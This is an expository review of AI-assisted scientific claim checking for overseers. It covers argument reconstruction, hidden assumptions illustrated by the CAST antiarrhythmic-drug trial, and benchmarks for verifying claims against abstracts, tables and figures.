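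Large models can do much better than small specialised ones on texts unlike those the small models were trained on. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified relations in parliamentary debates with an F1 of 0.78, without any examples, while a small model trained on eight other argument datasets scored 0.27. The small models that Caputo and colleagues trained on trial abstracts also did poorly on student essays, scoring only 0.21 to 0.29 for segmentation. A claim checker will have to handle papers from many fields in which nobody has annotated arguments, so a large general model may be the safer choice even if a specialised one does better on familiar text.

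A high score can also come from an easy test. *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) removed parts of arguments and asked models to choose the missing part from five options. For chains of reasoning, GPT-4o scored 0.90 on the Dr. Inventor papers but only 0.49 on AbstRCT. The researchers traced the high score to the incorrect answer options, which they had drawn at random from several hundred components of a paper. Many were on unrelated topics, so GPT-4o could rule them out without following the argument.

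The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. But better models would not remove the disagreements among the human annotators.

### Systems that reconstruct whole arguments

Pirozelli and colleagues' full system builds a graph from the top down. It identifies the main conclusion, prompts a language model to find the components that support or attack it, and then repeats this for each of those components. Further steps distinguish linked from convergent premises, identify undercuts and add unstated premises.

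The researchers tested all these steps on 42 short textbook arguments about everyday and philosophical topics. The system identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. Where its graph shared at least two components with the textbook's, it got 81% of the links right. Two raters gave its handling of linked premises and undercuts average scores of about 2.9 out of 3, but only eight of the arguments contained undercuts.

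AbstRCT was the only scientific corpus in the study. When testing the system on it, the researchers switched off the steps for linked premises, undercuts and unstated premises, because AbstRCT does not label them. The study therefore did not measure how well the system finds a faulty step in a scientific argument.

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called GAAR that adds a logical check. A language model first looks for fallacies and rewrites the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, including unstated premises, which make up about 41% of the total. The model then translates the list into formal logic, and a separate program tests whether the premises imply the conclusion and removes any premises not needed to prove it.

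Next, the language model translates the result back into ordinary language and compares it with the original text. It checks that no premise is misstated (accuracy), that no essential premise is missing (completeness) and that no premise is unnecessary (parsimony). If the reconstruction fails a check, the system tries again with feedback on what went wrong.

In GAAR's test reconstructions, the premises always implied the conclusion. Prompting alone achieved this 81% of the time with GPT-5.2, the best model tested, and 59% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model GAAR uses. But GAAR normally keeps revising until the logic program confirms that the premises imply the conclusion, and it can make almost any argument valid by adding a premise of the form "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true".

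For the heart-drug argument, the added premise would be that if A and B are true, the drugs will save lives. This premise is just as doubtful as the original step, but stating it lets a reader see the doubtful step and question it, whereas a green tick beside the word "valid" would be misleading.

GAAR had little advantage over GPT-5.2 in representing what the original arguments meant. When a language model compared their reconstructions, it chose GPT-5.2's in 49% of the cases that weren't ties. The arguments averaged about 270 words and came from debating handbooks, a debate website, newspaper opinion pieces and AI-written texts, with none from scientific papers. An earlier version of the system, AAR, reconstructed criticisms from reviews of AI conference papers, which are closer to science but still much shorter than a paper.

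### Whether a text has one correct graph

Scoring a system against a single answer key assumes that each text has one correct graph. Lauscher and colleagues doubt this, because annotators who start from the same components can often link them in several valid ways. Pirozelli and colleagues found that their system often merged sentences that the textbook had separated, without changing the meaning. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) makes the more basic point that arguments in ordinary language do not come with explicit sets of premises, so any formal version is an approximation. If there is no single correct graph, a low score may not mean that a graph is wrong, and an overseer cannot settle a dispute by appealing to one.

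One reply is that a graph can be useful to an overseer even if it isn't unique. In the heart-drug argument, one graph might show a trial's result as a separate node supporting B, while another includes it in B. Either would lead a reader to ask whether suppressing irregular heartbeats prevents deaths. But a graph that showed A and B as convergent would be harmful, because a reader who learned that the drugs did not suppress irregular heartbeats might think that A still supported the conclusion.

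The reply works only if most disagreements between graphs are harmless, and the usual agreement scores do not distinguish harmless disagreements from harmful ones. A more relevant test would check whether different annotators' graphs agree on which premises, if false, would leave the conclusion unsupported. A usable graph also needs the important unstated premises. A graph without them is "partial and potentially misleading", according to *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026).

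Differences between graphs could even help an overseer. Pirozelli and colleagues noticed that their system produced quite different graphs when run repeatedly on the same text, and they suggest choosing the most coherent one. A checker could instead show the overseer the passages where the graphs differ on what the conclusion depends on. Those passages may be ambiguous, so the overseer could read them first.

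### Asking authors for the graph

Ma proposes that human and AI authors publish the graph themselves, as a "blueprint" alongside each paper, so that nobody has to recover it from prose. People would still read the paper, but they would use the blueprint to check its claims. The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to divide long proofs into small statements that a computer can check one at a time. Most scientific claims have no such automatic test, so a blueprint is only meant to make them easier to inspect.

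Ma's prototype is a typed graph, in which every node and edge has a label for its role. The main nodes are claims, evidence and assumptions. Others hold definitions, open questions and objections to particular claims (called "risks"). A "synthesis" node represents premises that support a conclusion only together, such as A and B in the heart-drug argument. Edges show relations such as support and contradiction, and each node's status records how settled the author considers it.

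A reviewer could examine one claim together with its evidence and assumptions, without first working out the structure of the whole paper. If the reviewer doubted the claim, they could attach a risk node, and the author would have to answer it or change the claim's status. Different people or AI systems could review different parts at the same time. Simple software could also flag structural problems, such as a claim that the author marks as supported but that has no incoming support edge.

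A blueprint would also partly address the objection that a text has no single correct graph. It records the argument the author chooses to defend, so reviewers can hold the author to it even if the prose allows other readings. Ma acknowledges that a blueprint might still favor one interpretation too strongly, and that some research, such as ethnography, may not fit the format.

Ma thinks earlier attempts to publish science in structured form stalled because authors did the extra work and gained little from it. AI agents could now do much of that work. But Ma expects authors to make most early blueprints after finishing the research. An AI system that wrote the paper without first planning its argument would then have to reconstruct the graph from its own prose. This would be argument mining, open to the same errors, and done by an author with an interest in making the argument look sound.

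Authors can also hide the hard part of an argument inside one large node, especially a synthesis node, whose text can be as long and vague as a paragraph in a paper. The software can warn about suspicious patterns but cannot judge whether the graph divides the argument well. An author could also invent a plausible blueprint from nothing. Ma argues that explicit links would at least make some inconsistencies easier to find, because a reviewer could check whether a piece of evidence supports the claim it is linked to.

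Ma has built a prototype but has not yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers time or help them find more errors. The paper proposes comparing how many errors people find with blueprints and with ordinary papers. A fair comparison would also have to count the time that authors spend making the blueprints and reviewers spend checking that each blueprint matches its paper.

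## Hidden assumptions

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. "The samples thawed overnight, so the results are unreliable" is an enthymeme because it leaves out the premise that thawing damages the samples.

A doubtful premise can pass unnoticed if the author leaves it out. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes a study of Italian election slogans in which voters mostly let contestable claims pass when a slogan only implied them, but objected when trial versions stated them openly. If scientific reviewers behave at all like those voters, a claim checker could help just by stating the missing premise. But it would have to choose the right premise, and people mean different things by "the argument's assumption".

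### Three senses of "assumption"

In logic, an argument's assumption is a premise that would make the argument valid if added, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. For the heart-drug argument, one such premise is "Giving people who have had a heart attack any drug that suppresses these heartbeats will save lives". With this added, the conclusion follows from the premise that the drugs suppress the heartbeats. The premise that links the heartbeats to sudden death becomes redundant, although any doctor would have given it as a reason.

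"Assumption" can also mean something the author relied on. Doctors who accepted the heart-drug argument probably believed that the irregular heartbeats helped to cause the deaths. A checker that attributes such a belief to an author can be wrong, and Pastor and Oostdijk repeat argumentation theorists' warning that filling in someone else's argument risks creating a straw man. The author may also never have thought about it. In *MISSCI*, a benchmark of false health claims, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who skims a study and claims that a drug cures a disease, without noticing that the experiments used only cells in a dish. The claim depends on results in cells carrying over to patients, even though the person never consciously assumed that they do.

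The assumptions that matter most to an overseer are the ones doubtful enough to need checking. Most of an argument's assumptions are not in doubt. For example, the heart-drug argument depends on patients taking their pills, but a reviewer would not start by checking that.

A logic program can test whether adding a premise makes an argument valid, and an author can say whether they relied on that premise. Judging whether the premise is doubtful takes knowledge of the field.

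### The triviality problem

Validity is the easiest of these properties to test automatically, but it is also too easy to achieve. GAAR, the system that checks its reconstructions with a logic program, can make almost any argument valid by adding the premise "if P, then c", where P stands for all the stated premises together and c for the conclusion:

P, (P → c) ⊢ c

Any argument becomes logically valid if we add the assumption that its premises imply its conclusion. Adding this assumption validates the argument that the heart drugs will save lives, but it also validates an argument from the same evidence that the drugs will cause deaths, and even "The moon is round, so the drugs will save lives".

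The added premise, "if P, then c", belongs to the argument. If the stated premises P and some other premise q together imply the conclusion c, then q implies "if P, then c". Any premise that makes the argument valid therefore commits the author to at least that conditional. But when P is true, the conditional is true exactly when c is. Checking it then means checking the conclusion, so the overseer still doesn't know where to look for an error.

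A more informative assumption has to claim more. Researchers can test the assumption that "suppressing the heartbeats removes the danger they signal", but the argument could hold without it, because the drugs might save lives in some other way. As an assumption becomes more specific, the risk grows that the author never relied on it.

Pastor and Oostdijk use validity only to test whether anything is still missing from an argument. They also require the added premise to fit an argumentation scheme, which is a common pattern of reasoning. In one tweet from their collection, the writer argues that a vaccine's ability to prevent infection was unproven because Deborah Birx, a former White House coronavirus coordinator, said so. In this scheme, a person's being in a position to know about a subject is a reason to believe what they say about it. The unstated premise is that Birx was in a position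 to know about vaccines, which a reader can check.

The heart-drug argument also fits a pattern: if a sign comes before a disease and a treatment removes the sign, then the treatment prevents the disease. Stated this generally, the pattern has obvious counterexamples. Smokers with stained fingers have a high risk of lung cancer, but scrubbing off the stains does not lower that risk.

People often disagree about what an argument leaves unstated, even with schemes to guide them. Pastor and Oostdijk had at least three annotators read each of 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. Agreement on whether a tweet left out a premise or conclusion was only 0.516, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. In an earlier project that Pastor and Oostdijk cite, annotators wrote missing premises in their own words, and their answers had a word overlap of 32%. Agreement might be higher for scientific papers,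 which give more context than tweets, but a checker that presents a single reconstruction as *the* hidden assumption probably conveys too much certainty.

### How the heart-drug argument failed

Good evidence supported both stated premises of the heart-drug argument. Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky analysed 24-hour heart recordings from 430 people who had recently had a heart attack (*Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, 1982). Those with at least 10 extra heartbeats an hour were 2.6 times as likely to die within a year as the others. Frequent or repeated extra beats still predicted death after the researchers allowed for other risk factors.

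The evidence that drugs suppress these beats came partly from a pilot study of 502 patients. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) reports that the drug flecainide met the study's standard for suppression in 83% of patients and encainide in 70%, compared with 37% for placebo. Patients also seemed to tolerate the drugs well.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested whether the conclusion followed from these premises. Researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them (75%), found one that suppressed the extra beats. They randomly assigned only these patients to receive a drug or a placebo in the main comparison. The premise that the drugs suppress extra beats was therefore true, at least initially, of the patients being compared.

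The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results for encainide and flecainide after an average of 10 months:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

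The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients who took them, and the researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. A second trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. It also ended early, partly because of excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of both trials.

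The unstated premise that suppressing the extra heartbeats with these drugs would prevent deaths was false, but the trial did not establish why. The extra beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart, the drugs may have done separate harm, or both.

The table shows the verdicts that an accurate checker could have given before and after the trial.

| Claim | Before the trial | After the trial |
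|---|---|---|
| Frequent irregular heartbeats are linked to sudden death. | Supported | Supported |
| The drugs suppress these heartbeats. | Supported | Supported |
| *Unstated:* Suppressing these heartbeats with the drugs prevents deaths. | Not settled | Contradicted |
| Giving the drugs after a heart attack will save lives. | Not settled | Contradicted |

Before the trial, a checker that assessed only the stated claims would have left out the third row. Its other verdicts would have been correct, but "not settled" would hardly have stood out, because the main conclusion of almost any new paper is unsettled until someone else tests it. A checker that treated the premises as sufficient evidence for the conclusion would have done worse, marking all three claims as supported. A checker that assessed only the premises would have marked both as supported before and after the trial.

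The argument omitted this assumption, but it appeared in the medical literature. Bigger and colleagues noted that no definitive trial had shown whether controlling the extra beats would reduce deaths, in the same abstract that gave evidence for both premises. A checker with a good search tool could have found that sentence in 1982 if it had identified the unstated premise and searched for evidence on it. But it could not have settled the question, which required a trial and took seven more years to answer.

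People later drew conclusions from CAST that rested on a new hidden assumption, that its results applied to other kinds of patients. The *Preliminary report* had cautioned that nobody knew whether this was true. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's uses, argues that doctors nevertheless extended the results to people with heart conditions the trial had never studied.

### Choosing between two assumptions

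*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) presents a test of hidden assumptions built from readers' comments on New York Times debates. Each of the 1,970 items gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate premises, called warrants. One warrant makes the reason support the claim, and the other makes it support the opposite claim. A model has to choose the warrant that fits the original argument.

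Crowd workers first wrote a warrant, or unstated assumption, that would make an argument's reason support the opposite claim. For example, one commenter had argued that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence. Someone could use the same reason in favour of declawing by assuming that "most house cats don't face enemies". A small edit produced the warrant for the original argument, "most house cats face enemies", and also exposed the argument's weak point.

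A checker could use the same technique to look for doubtful assumptions. For the heart drugs, the checker would look for an assumption that makes the evidence a reason to expect more deaths. One such assumption is that drugs strong enough to suppress the extra beats might also trigger more dangerous ones. Habernal and colleagues found that some reasons cannot plausibly support the opposite claim, so the technique will not always work.

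Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, chose the right warrant on the test 77% of the time in its best run. Untrained people averaged 80%, and guessing would score 50%. But BERT still reached 71% when the researchers removed the claim and the reason, which left no argument to understand.

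BERT was relying on word cues. For instance, when only one of the two warrants contained the word "not", that warrant was correct 61% of the time. When Niven and Kao removed these cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, BERT's best score fell to 53%.

BERT's failure is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, but it is a good reason to check how any model scores when part of the argument is missing. The task also supplies the candidate premises, so it doesn't test the hardest part of a checker's work, which is finding them. A correct answer only has to fit the argument, however bad the argument is. For example, one commenter reasoned that marijuana is not a gateway drug because milk isn't one either. The correct warrant is "milk is similar to marijuana", and a model that chooses it gets full marks even if it can't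 identify the warrant as absurd.

### Rebuilding a faulty step

Glockner and colleagues set models the harder task of writing the missing premise themselves. MISSCI contains 184 arguments for false health claims, mostly about COVID-19, that misrepresent real studies. The researchers reconstructed the arguments from articles by HealthFeedback, a fact-checking organisation that works with scientists. Each argument has this form:

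accurate premise + false unstated premises ⇒ false claim

The arrow means "strongly support" here, because evidence from a study rarely proves a claim. For example, the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 rested on a study in which chloroquine, a related drug, reduced infection of cells by SARS-CoV-1, a different coronavirus from the one that causes COVID-19. The claim therefore needs two unstated premises: that what works in cells works in people, and that the two viruses respond alike.

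For each gap, the model received the claim, the accurate premise and a short statement about the study that exposed the problem, such as that it used cells. The model had to write the false premise and choose its type from a list of nine fallacies. The table shows results for two models from 2023, both given the same prompt.

| | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps for which the model's first answer named a correct fallacy | 32% | 22% | 13% |
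| Arguments with at least one such gap | 57% | 42% | 26% |
| Premises that bridged the gap, as judged by people | 67% | 23% | Not tested |

GPT-4 wrote a suitable premise 87% of the time when the prompt described the logical form of each fallacy. This result matters more to an overseer than the fallacy scores, since a reader can question a premise without knowing the name of its fallacy. Human annotators also had trouble agreeing on the names, with an agreement of 0.52.

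People also missed gaps. On average, a single annotator found 72.5% of the gaps in the final version of an argument, which combined the work of three annotators. A checker could therefore be useful even if it found only the gaps that one careful reader would overlook.

MISSCI cannot show how often a model would do that, because the model receives the statement that exposes each gap. In the heart-drug case, this would be like telling the checker that nobody had compared deaths with and without the drugs. The benchmark also contains only false claims, so a model that invented a fallacy in every sound argument would lose no points. Glockner and colleagues warn that their results do not show how models perform on accurate claims. Newer models would probably score higher, but the benchmark would still have these limits.

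### Testing generated premises by logic

Two papers from 2026 combine a language model that proposes premises with software that tests them. The earlier one, *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), uses the language model DeepSeek v3.2 to write one, two or three short statements leading from a premise to a claim. Other programs translate the sentences into logical formulas and treat phrases that are similar enough as the same. A logic solver then tests whether the premises imply the claim.

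Feng and Hunter used 250 arguments from Habernal and colleagues' test and 250 everyday stories from another dataset. In the stories, the missing premise explains how the first event led to the last. The table shows how often the solver found that the claim followed.

| Premises added | Arguments | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| The dataset's own premise | 29.2% | 52.0% |
| One generated statement | 48.0% | 62.4% |
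| Two generated statements | 49.6% | 66.0% |
| Three generated statements | 56.0% | 71.6% |

The generated statements helped much more than the premises people had written. The human premises may have left out further steps, which the model filled in. Alternatively, the model may have used wording closer to the claim, making it easier for the software to match the two. The first row gives some support to the second explanation. The solver accepted more than a quarter of these arguments with nothing added, even though they are supposed to be incomplete, so the matching may be too loose.

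Feng and Hunter needed examples that the solver should reject, so they also had the model write chains of statements leading away from each claim. A language model can therefore write plausible steps toward or away from a claim on request. This is a subtler version of the triviality problem, because a model's ability to write a chain to a conclusion is little evidence that the conclusion is true.

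In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, the same researchers told the model whether a premise supported or contradicted a claim and asked for statements that would justify the relation. They tested 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts, split equally between support, contradiction and no relation. The software identified the relation correctly for 42.6% of the pairs without generated premises and 55.5% with four steps, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

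Part of this gain comes from information a checker would lack. The model had the right answer when it wrote the premises, and it wrote them only for related pairs. A checker has to work out whether a premise supports a conclusion. If it assumes from the start that the premise does, it will produce a justification for a bad step as readily as for a good one.

The generated steps can still give an overseer something specific to check. In one example, the argument is that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they smell. The model's steps included "Odor indicates poor waste decomposition" and "Air pollution harms human health". The first is more doubtful, and a checker could look for evidence on it separately.

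But when the researchers asked for a single premise, the model generated "Odor is a negative environmental impact", which does not mention decomposition. Evidence that smelly waste can decompose properly would undermine the longer chain but not the shorter one. An overseer therefore needs to know whether an argument depends on a generated premise before rejecting the argument over it.

### Finding the assumption that matters in a full paper

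None of these tests measures whether a model finds the assumption that matters in a full scientific paper. They use tweets, news comments, everyday stories, short argumentative texts and single health claims. The six earlier datasets that Pastor and Oostdijk review consist of short texts, student essays and online debates. Pirozelli and colleagues' argument-mining system can add unstated premises, but they switched off that step when they tested it on clinical trial abstracts. Tests with planted flaws in research logic come closer, but a planted flaw leaves something in the text to find, which an unstated premise may not do.

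A full paper depends on so many assumptions that a checker could list dozens of correct ones and obscure the few that matter. The heart-drug argument assumed that patients would keep taking the drugs, but more than 70% of those who started the pilot study's follow-up on encainide, flecainide or moricizine did so until the end. The assumption that the drugs were safe deserved more attention, because the pilot divided 502 patients among four drugs and a placebo, leaving each group too small to reveal a moderate increase in deaths. The argument also assumed that frequent extra beats contributed to deaths. Bigger and colleagues had found that these beats were strongly associated with other signs of heart damage, which gave some reason to suspect that they were a symptom of the damage instead. A useful checker would put the assumptions about safety and extra beats first and explain why.

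Researchers could use past scientific reversals to test whether a model can find hidden assumptions. They could give it the papers available before a decisive trial, ask which assumptions most needed checking, and see whether the one that failed was near the top of its list. They would also need to include arguments that held up, so that a model could not score well by doubting everything. The reversals would have to be more recent than the model's training data, which rules out CAST. The test would cover only assumptions that somebody eventually examined.

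## Judging whether the evidence supports a claim

Once a checker has a list of claims and assumptions, it looks for evidence on each one and gives a verdict. A verdict of "supported" can mean several things. Suppose a paper states that a new battery keeps 90% of its capacity after 1,000 charges, and cites an earlier paper for this. A checker could try to answer four questions about the claim.

| Question | What the checker needs |
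|---|---|
| Is the claim in the cited source? | The earlier paper |
| Does the wider literature support it? | All the relevant studies, including any that disagree |
| Is it feasible? | Knowledge of what a skilled team could achieve with current science and technology |
| Is it true? | Reliable tests of the battery |

Whether a claim appears in its source, whether it is true, and whether what it describes is feasible are questions that can have different answers. A claim could be in its source but false if the source reports a misread measurement. A new battery design could be feasible even though nobody has built it. Most benchmarks test only whether a claim matches a given source, because people can settle that by reading the source.

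### How a verifier works

A verifier retrieves sources, selects relevant passages, compares them with the claim and gives a verdict. Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSciVerify*, describe a system that starts with the abstract of the cited paper and reads further only if it has to:

1. A language model extracts the title and any identifiers from the citation. The system uses these to look up the abstract in scholarly databases, and searches the web if that fails.
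2. GPT-5.4 decides whether the abstract supports the claim, contradicts it or contains too little information. If the abstract supports or contradicts the claim, the system stops there.
3. Otherwise, the system looks for the full paper and divides it into passages. It converts the claim and each passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and selects up to two passages whose vectors are most similar to the claim's.
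4. GPT-4 compares these passages with the claim and gives the final verdict, which can still be "not enough information".

The third step measures the similarity between a claim vector *c* and a passage vector *p* by the angle between them:

similarity = (c · p) / (|c| |p|)

Searching by vector similarity finds passages on the same topic as the claim, whether or not they agree with it. "The drug reduced deaths" and "The drug did not reduce deaths" would probably have similar vectors, so the last step still has to judge whether a passage supports the claim or contradicts it.

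Sadeghi and colleagues tested the system on SCITANCE, a collection of sentences in which one paper cites another, each paired with the cited paper's abstract. The test set had 91 items.

| Basis of the final verdict | Items | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 61 | 57 |
| Full text, with a verdict of "supports" or "contradicts" | 20 | 13 |
| Full text, still "not enough information" | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 79 |

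The system settled 67% of the items without the full text. Its micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each item gets exactly one verdict, was 86.7%, compared with 82.2% for GPT-4 reading only the abstracts. The gain is about four items, and the test is so small that the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

The test also shows little about the value of reading full papers, because SCITANCE's answer key is based on the abstracts. According to the key, the abstract already contained the evidence in the 13 cases the second stage got right, and GPT-5.4 had missed it. Some of the seven verdicts marked wrong may be correct readings of evidence that appears only in the full text.

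Models also differ in how readily they give a definite verdict. On 565 other SCITANCE items, GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, marking as supported 34% of the claims that the abstract left unsettled. The second mistake is worse for an overseer, who has little reason to recheck a claim marked "supported". Sadeghi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for the first stage because its excess caution there only sends more claims to the second stage.

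### Claims checked against abstracts

SCITANCE is based on SciFact, a benchmark of 1,409 biomedical claims and 5,183 abstracts. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) had annotators rewrite sentences that cited other papers as atomic claims. An expert then negated some of the claims to produce false ones. Other annotators judged whether each cited abstract supported the claim, refuted it or had too little information, and marked the sentences that justified their answer. When annotators independently judged 232 of the claim-abstract pairs again, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.75.

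Wadden and colleagues did not label any claim as true or false overall, because that would take a systematic review by a team of experts. They used abstracts because they are faster to annotate than full papers, and annotators in earlier projects had often disagreed about full papers. About 37% of the cited abstracts contained no evidence for or against the claim, although the full papers may contain some.

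SciFact's negated claims are a possible weakness. The expert who wrote them tried to avoid obvious words such as "not", and a model that saw only the claims did poorly, which suggests that the wording gave few clues about which were false. But Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *SciTab*, examined 100 of the refuted claims and found that 85 simply added a negation word. Most of SciFact's false claims are therefore plain reversals, even if models did not exploit the wording. A reviewer also has to catch subtler errors, such as a result stated too broadly.

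SciFact gives a checker only a small collection to search. In *SciFact-Open*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) tested 279 SciFact claims against 500,000 abstracts. Annotators could not read every abstract for every claim, so they examined the 732 claim-abstract pairs that four existing systems had rated most likely to contain evidence, and found evidence in only 251.

Five systems had F1 scores 16 to 32 points lower on SciFact-Open than on SciFact. The largest fall was for a system whose training had included no irrelevant abstracts, and its precision dropped from 64% to 25%. These systems date from 2022 or earlier, and current models would probably do better. But the annotators also found two problems that a better model would still face:

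- **Evidence about a narrower or broader subject.** In 44% of the 206 pairs they examined for this, the evidence did not match the scope of the claim. For example, one claim was that teaching hospitals provide better care, but the supporting study covered only women with gynaecological cancer.
- **Conflicting evidence.** Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had one that supported the claim and another that refuted it. Often the studies differed in scope. Most of the evidence contradicted the claim that alcohol reduces cancer risk, but one abstract suggested that it may reduce the risk of thyroid cancer.

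A checker that stops at the first relevant study could therefore return either verdict on the alcohol claim. SciFact-Open cannot measure how often a checker misses evidence that none of the four systems found. Wadden and colleagues' search method recovered 82% of the evidence they already had from SciFact.

### Claims checked against tables and figures

Much of the evidence in a paper is in its tables and figures. To build SciTab, Lu and colleagues took 872 sentences in which computer scientists had commented on their own tables. A language model rewrote each sentence to mean the opposite with as few changes as possible. It also wrote new claims about the tables, and students kept those that the tables could not settle. In a sample of 100 of the final 1,225 claims, checking a claim took an average of nearly five steps, such as finding a cell or subtracting one number from another.

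For *SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), graduate students wrote 3,000 claims about 1,113 computer science papers. The claims were meant to require several kinds of evidence, so that a reader could not check them from the text alone. The students made about half of them false by inserting errors. A model sees only an excerpt, with fewer than 600 words of text on average and one or two tables or charts, so it doesn't have to search the whole paper.

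Both benchmarks contain false claims made by editing true ones, so a model may be able to spot them from their wording. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by editing the evidence instead of the claim. Annotators took real sentences from 180 papers on machine learning, language technology and medicine, then changed a number in the table or swapped two labels in the figure so that the evidence no longer supported the sentence.

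| Benchmark | Evidence | Source of the false cases | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 5,183 abstracts | An expert negated claims | Full papers, tables and figures |
| SciFact-Open | 500,000 abstracts | Mostly the same as SciFact | Full papers, tables and figures |
| SciTab | One table | A language model reversed claims | The rest of the paper, and fields other than computer science |
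| SciVer | Excerpts from one paper | Annotators inserted errors into claims | Unsettled claims, and fields other than computer science |
| SciClaimEval | One table or figure | Annotators edited the evidence | Unsettled claims, and evidence from other papers |

Few of the false cases are mistakes that scientists actually made. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that most of their false cases are fairly easy for people to spot, and that nobody knows how common such mismatches are in real papers.

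### Current scores

Published scores are hard to compare because researchers use different prompts, models and ways of selecting evidence, as *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) points out. Benchmark names can also be misleading. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports 87.3% accuracy on "SciFact-Open", but its version has 809 claims, the same number as SciFact's training set, and only 2,064 abstracts. This version also merges the "refuted" and "not enough information" labels, which makes the task easier.

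*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) reports a more comparable result for SciFact. Its AI agent gave the correct verdict on 85.3% of 300 claims when given the cited abstracts. The best model on SciVer in 2025, o4-mini, scored 77.7%, while two experts averaged 93.8% on a sample of 40 claims. On SciTab, only GPT-4 did much better than guessing in 2023. Current models would probably score higher on both SciVer and SciTab.

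The newest results are from SciClaimEval, a competition with 14 teams. A system gets credit for a claim only if it gives the correct verdict on both the original evidence and an edited version of it, so random guessing would score 25%. Two teams scored 98.1%, but the six highest-ranked systems all used the fact that each claim usually appeared twice, once with evidence that supported it and once with evidence that did not. They typically compared the two versions and gave them opposite verdicts. The best system that judged each version separately scored 73.8%.

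An overseer has only one version of a paper's evidence, so the lower score is more relevant. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team that tied for first place, also tested individual models without letting them compare the two versions. Claude Fable 5 scored 74.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.2%. When Fable 5 saw both versions and had to choose the one that supported the claim, it was right 97.7% of the time.

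Fable 5 got about 86% of individual verdicts right. A combination of three other models tended to err towards approval. When it gave both versions of the evidence the same verdict, it chose "supported" 65 times and "refuted" 31 times.

Bao and colleagues argue that most of their system's remaining errors were unavoidable, because swapping two labels in a chart leaves no visible trace. But the task was to decide whether the chart supported the claim, and a system that read the swapped labels correctly could detect the contradiction without knowing that anyone had edited the chart.

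### Selecting claims for human review

A checker that makes mistakes can still be useful if it sends doubtful claims to a person. Chen and colleagues tested this on 2,335 claims from three public collections: 1,535 about climate, 500 from general fact-checking and the 300 from SciFact. Their agent received each claim with its evidence and decided whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it, was missing or was mixed. It flagged every claim for review except those it judged to be supported.

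The agent chose the correct label for 67.6% of the claims, but it flagged 88.5% of those that needed review (1,270 of 1,435). The second number is higher because a claim with the wrong label can still be flagged for review. For example, the agent recognised only 23% of the claims with mixed evidence, but a person would still review any that it mislabelled "contradicted".

The agent also flagged 295 of the 900 supported claims, a false-positive rate of 33%. Its precision was still 81% because 61% of the claims in the test needed review. If only 5% needed review and the agent's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 12%, and it would flag more than a third of all claims for a person to check.

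The overall accuracy mostly reflects the climate claims, which make up two-thirds of the test. The agent got only 58.7% of these right, compared with 85.3% of the SciFact claims. Chen and colleagues explain that broad claims about climate often require combining several pieces of evidence. They gave the agent the evidence for every claim, so the results don't include any errors it would have made searching for evidence itself.

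### Judging feasibility

When nobody has published evidence on a claim, a checker can still assess whether the claim is feasible. *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as feasible if a skilled team with enough resources could achieve what it describes using current knowledge and technology. Ten materials scientists wrote 197 new claims about batteries, alloys, superconductors and semiconductors. They scored each from −2 (almost certainly infeasible) to +2 (almost certainly feasible) and explained their reasoning.

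One example written to show models the task is the claim "Gallium dopant enhances fracture toughness of iron alloy", which scores −2. Gallium melts at about 30°C, so it would be liquid while the alloy was being made. It would seep along the boundaries between the metal's grains and make the alloy more brittle. A checker could work this out from general knowledge of metals, without finding a study of that alloy.

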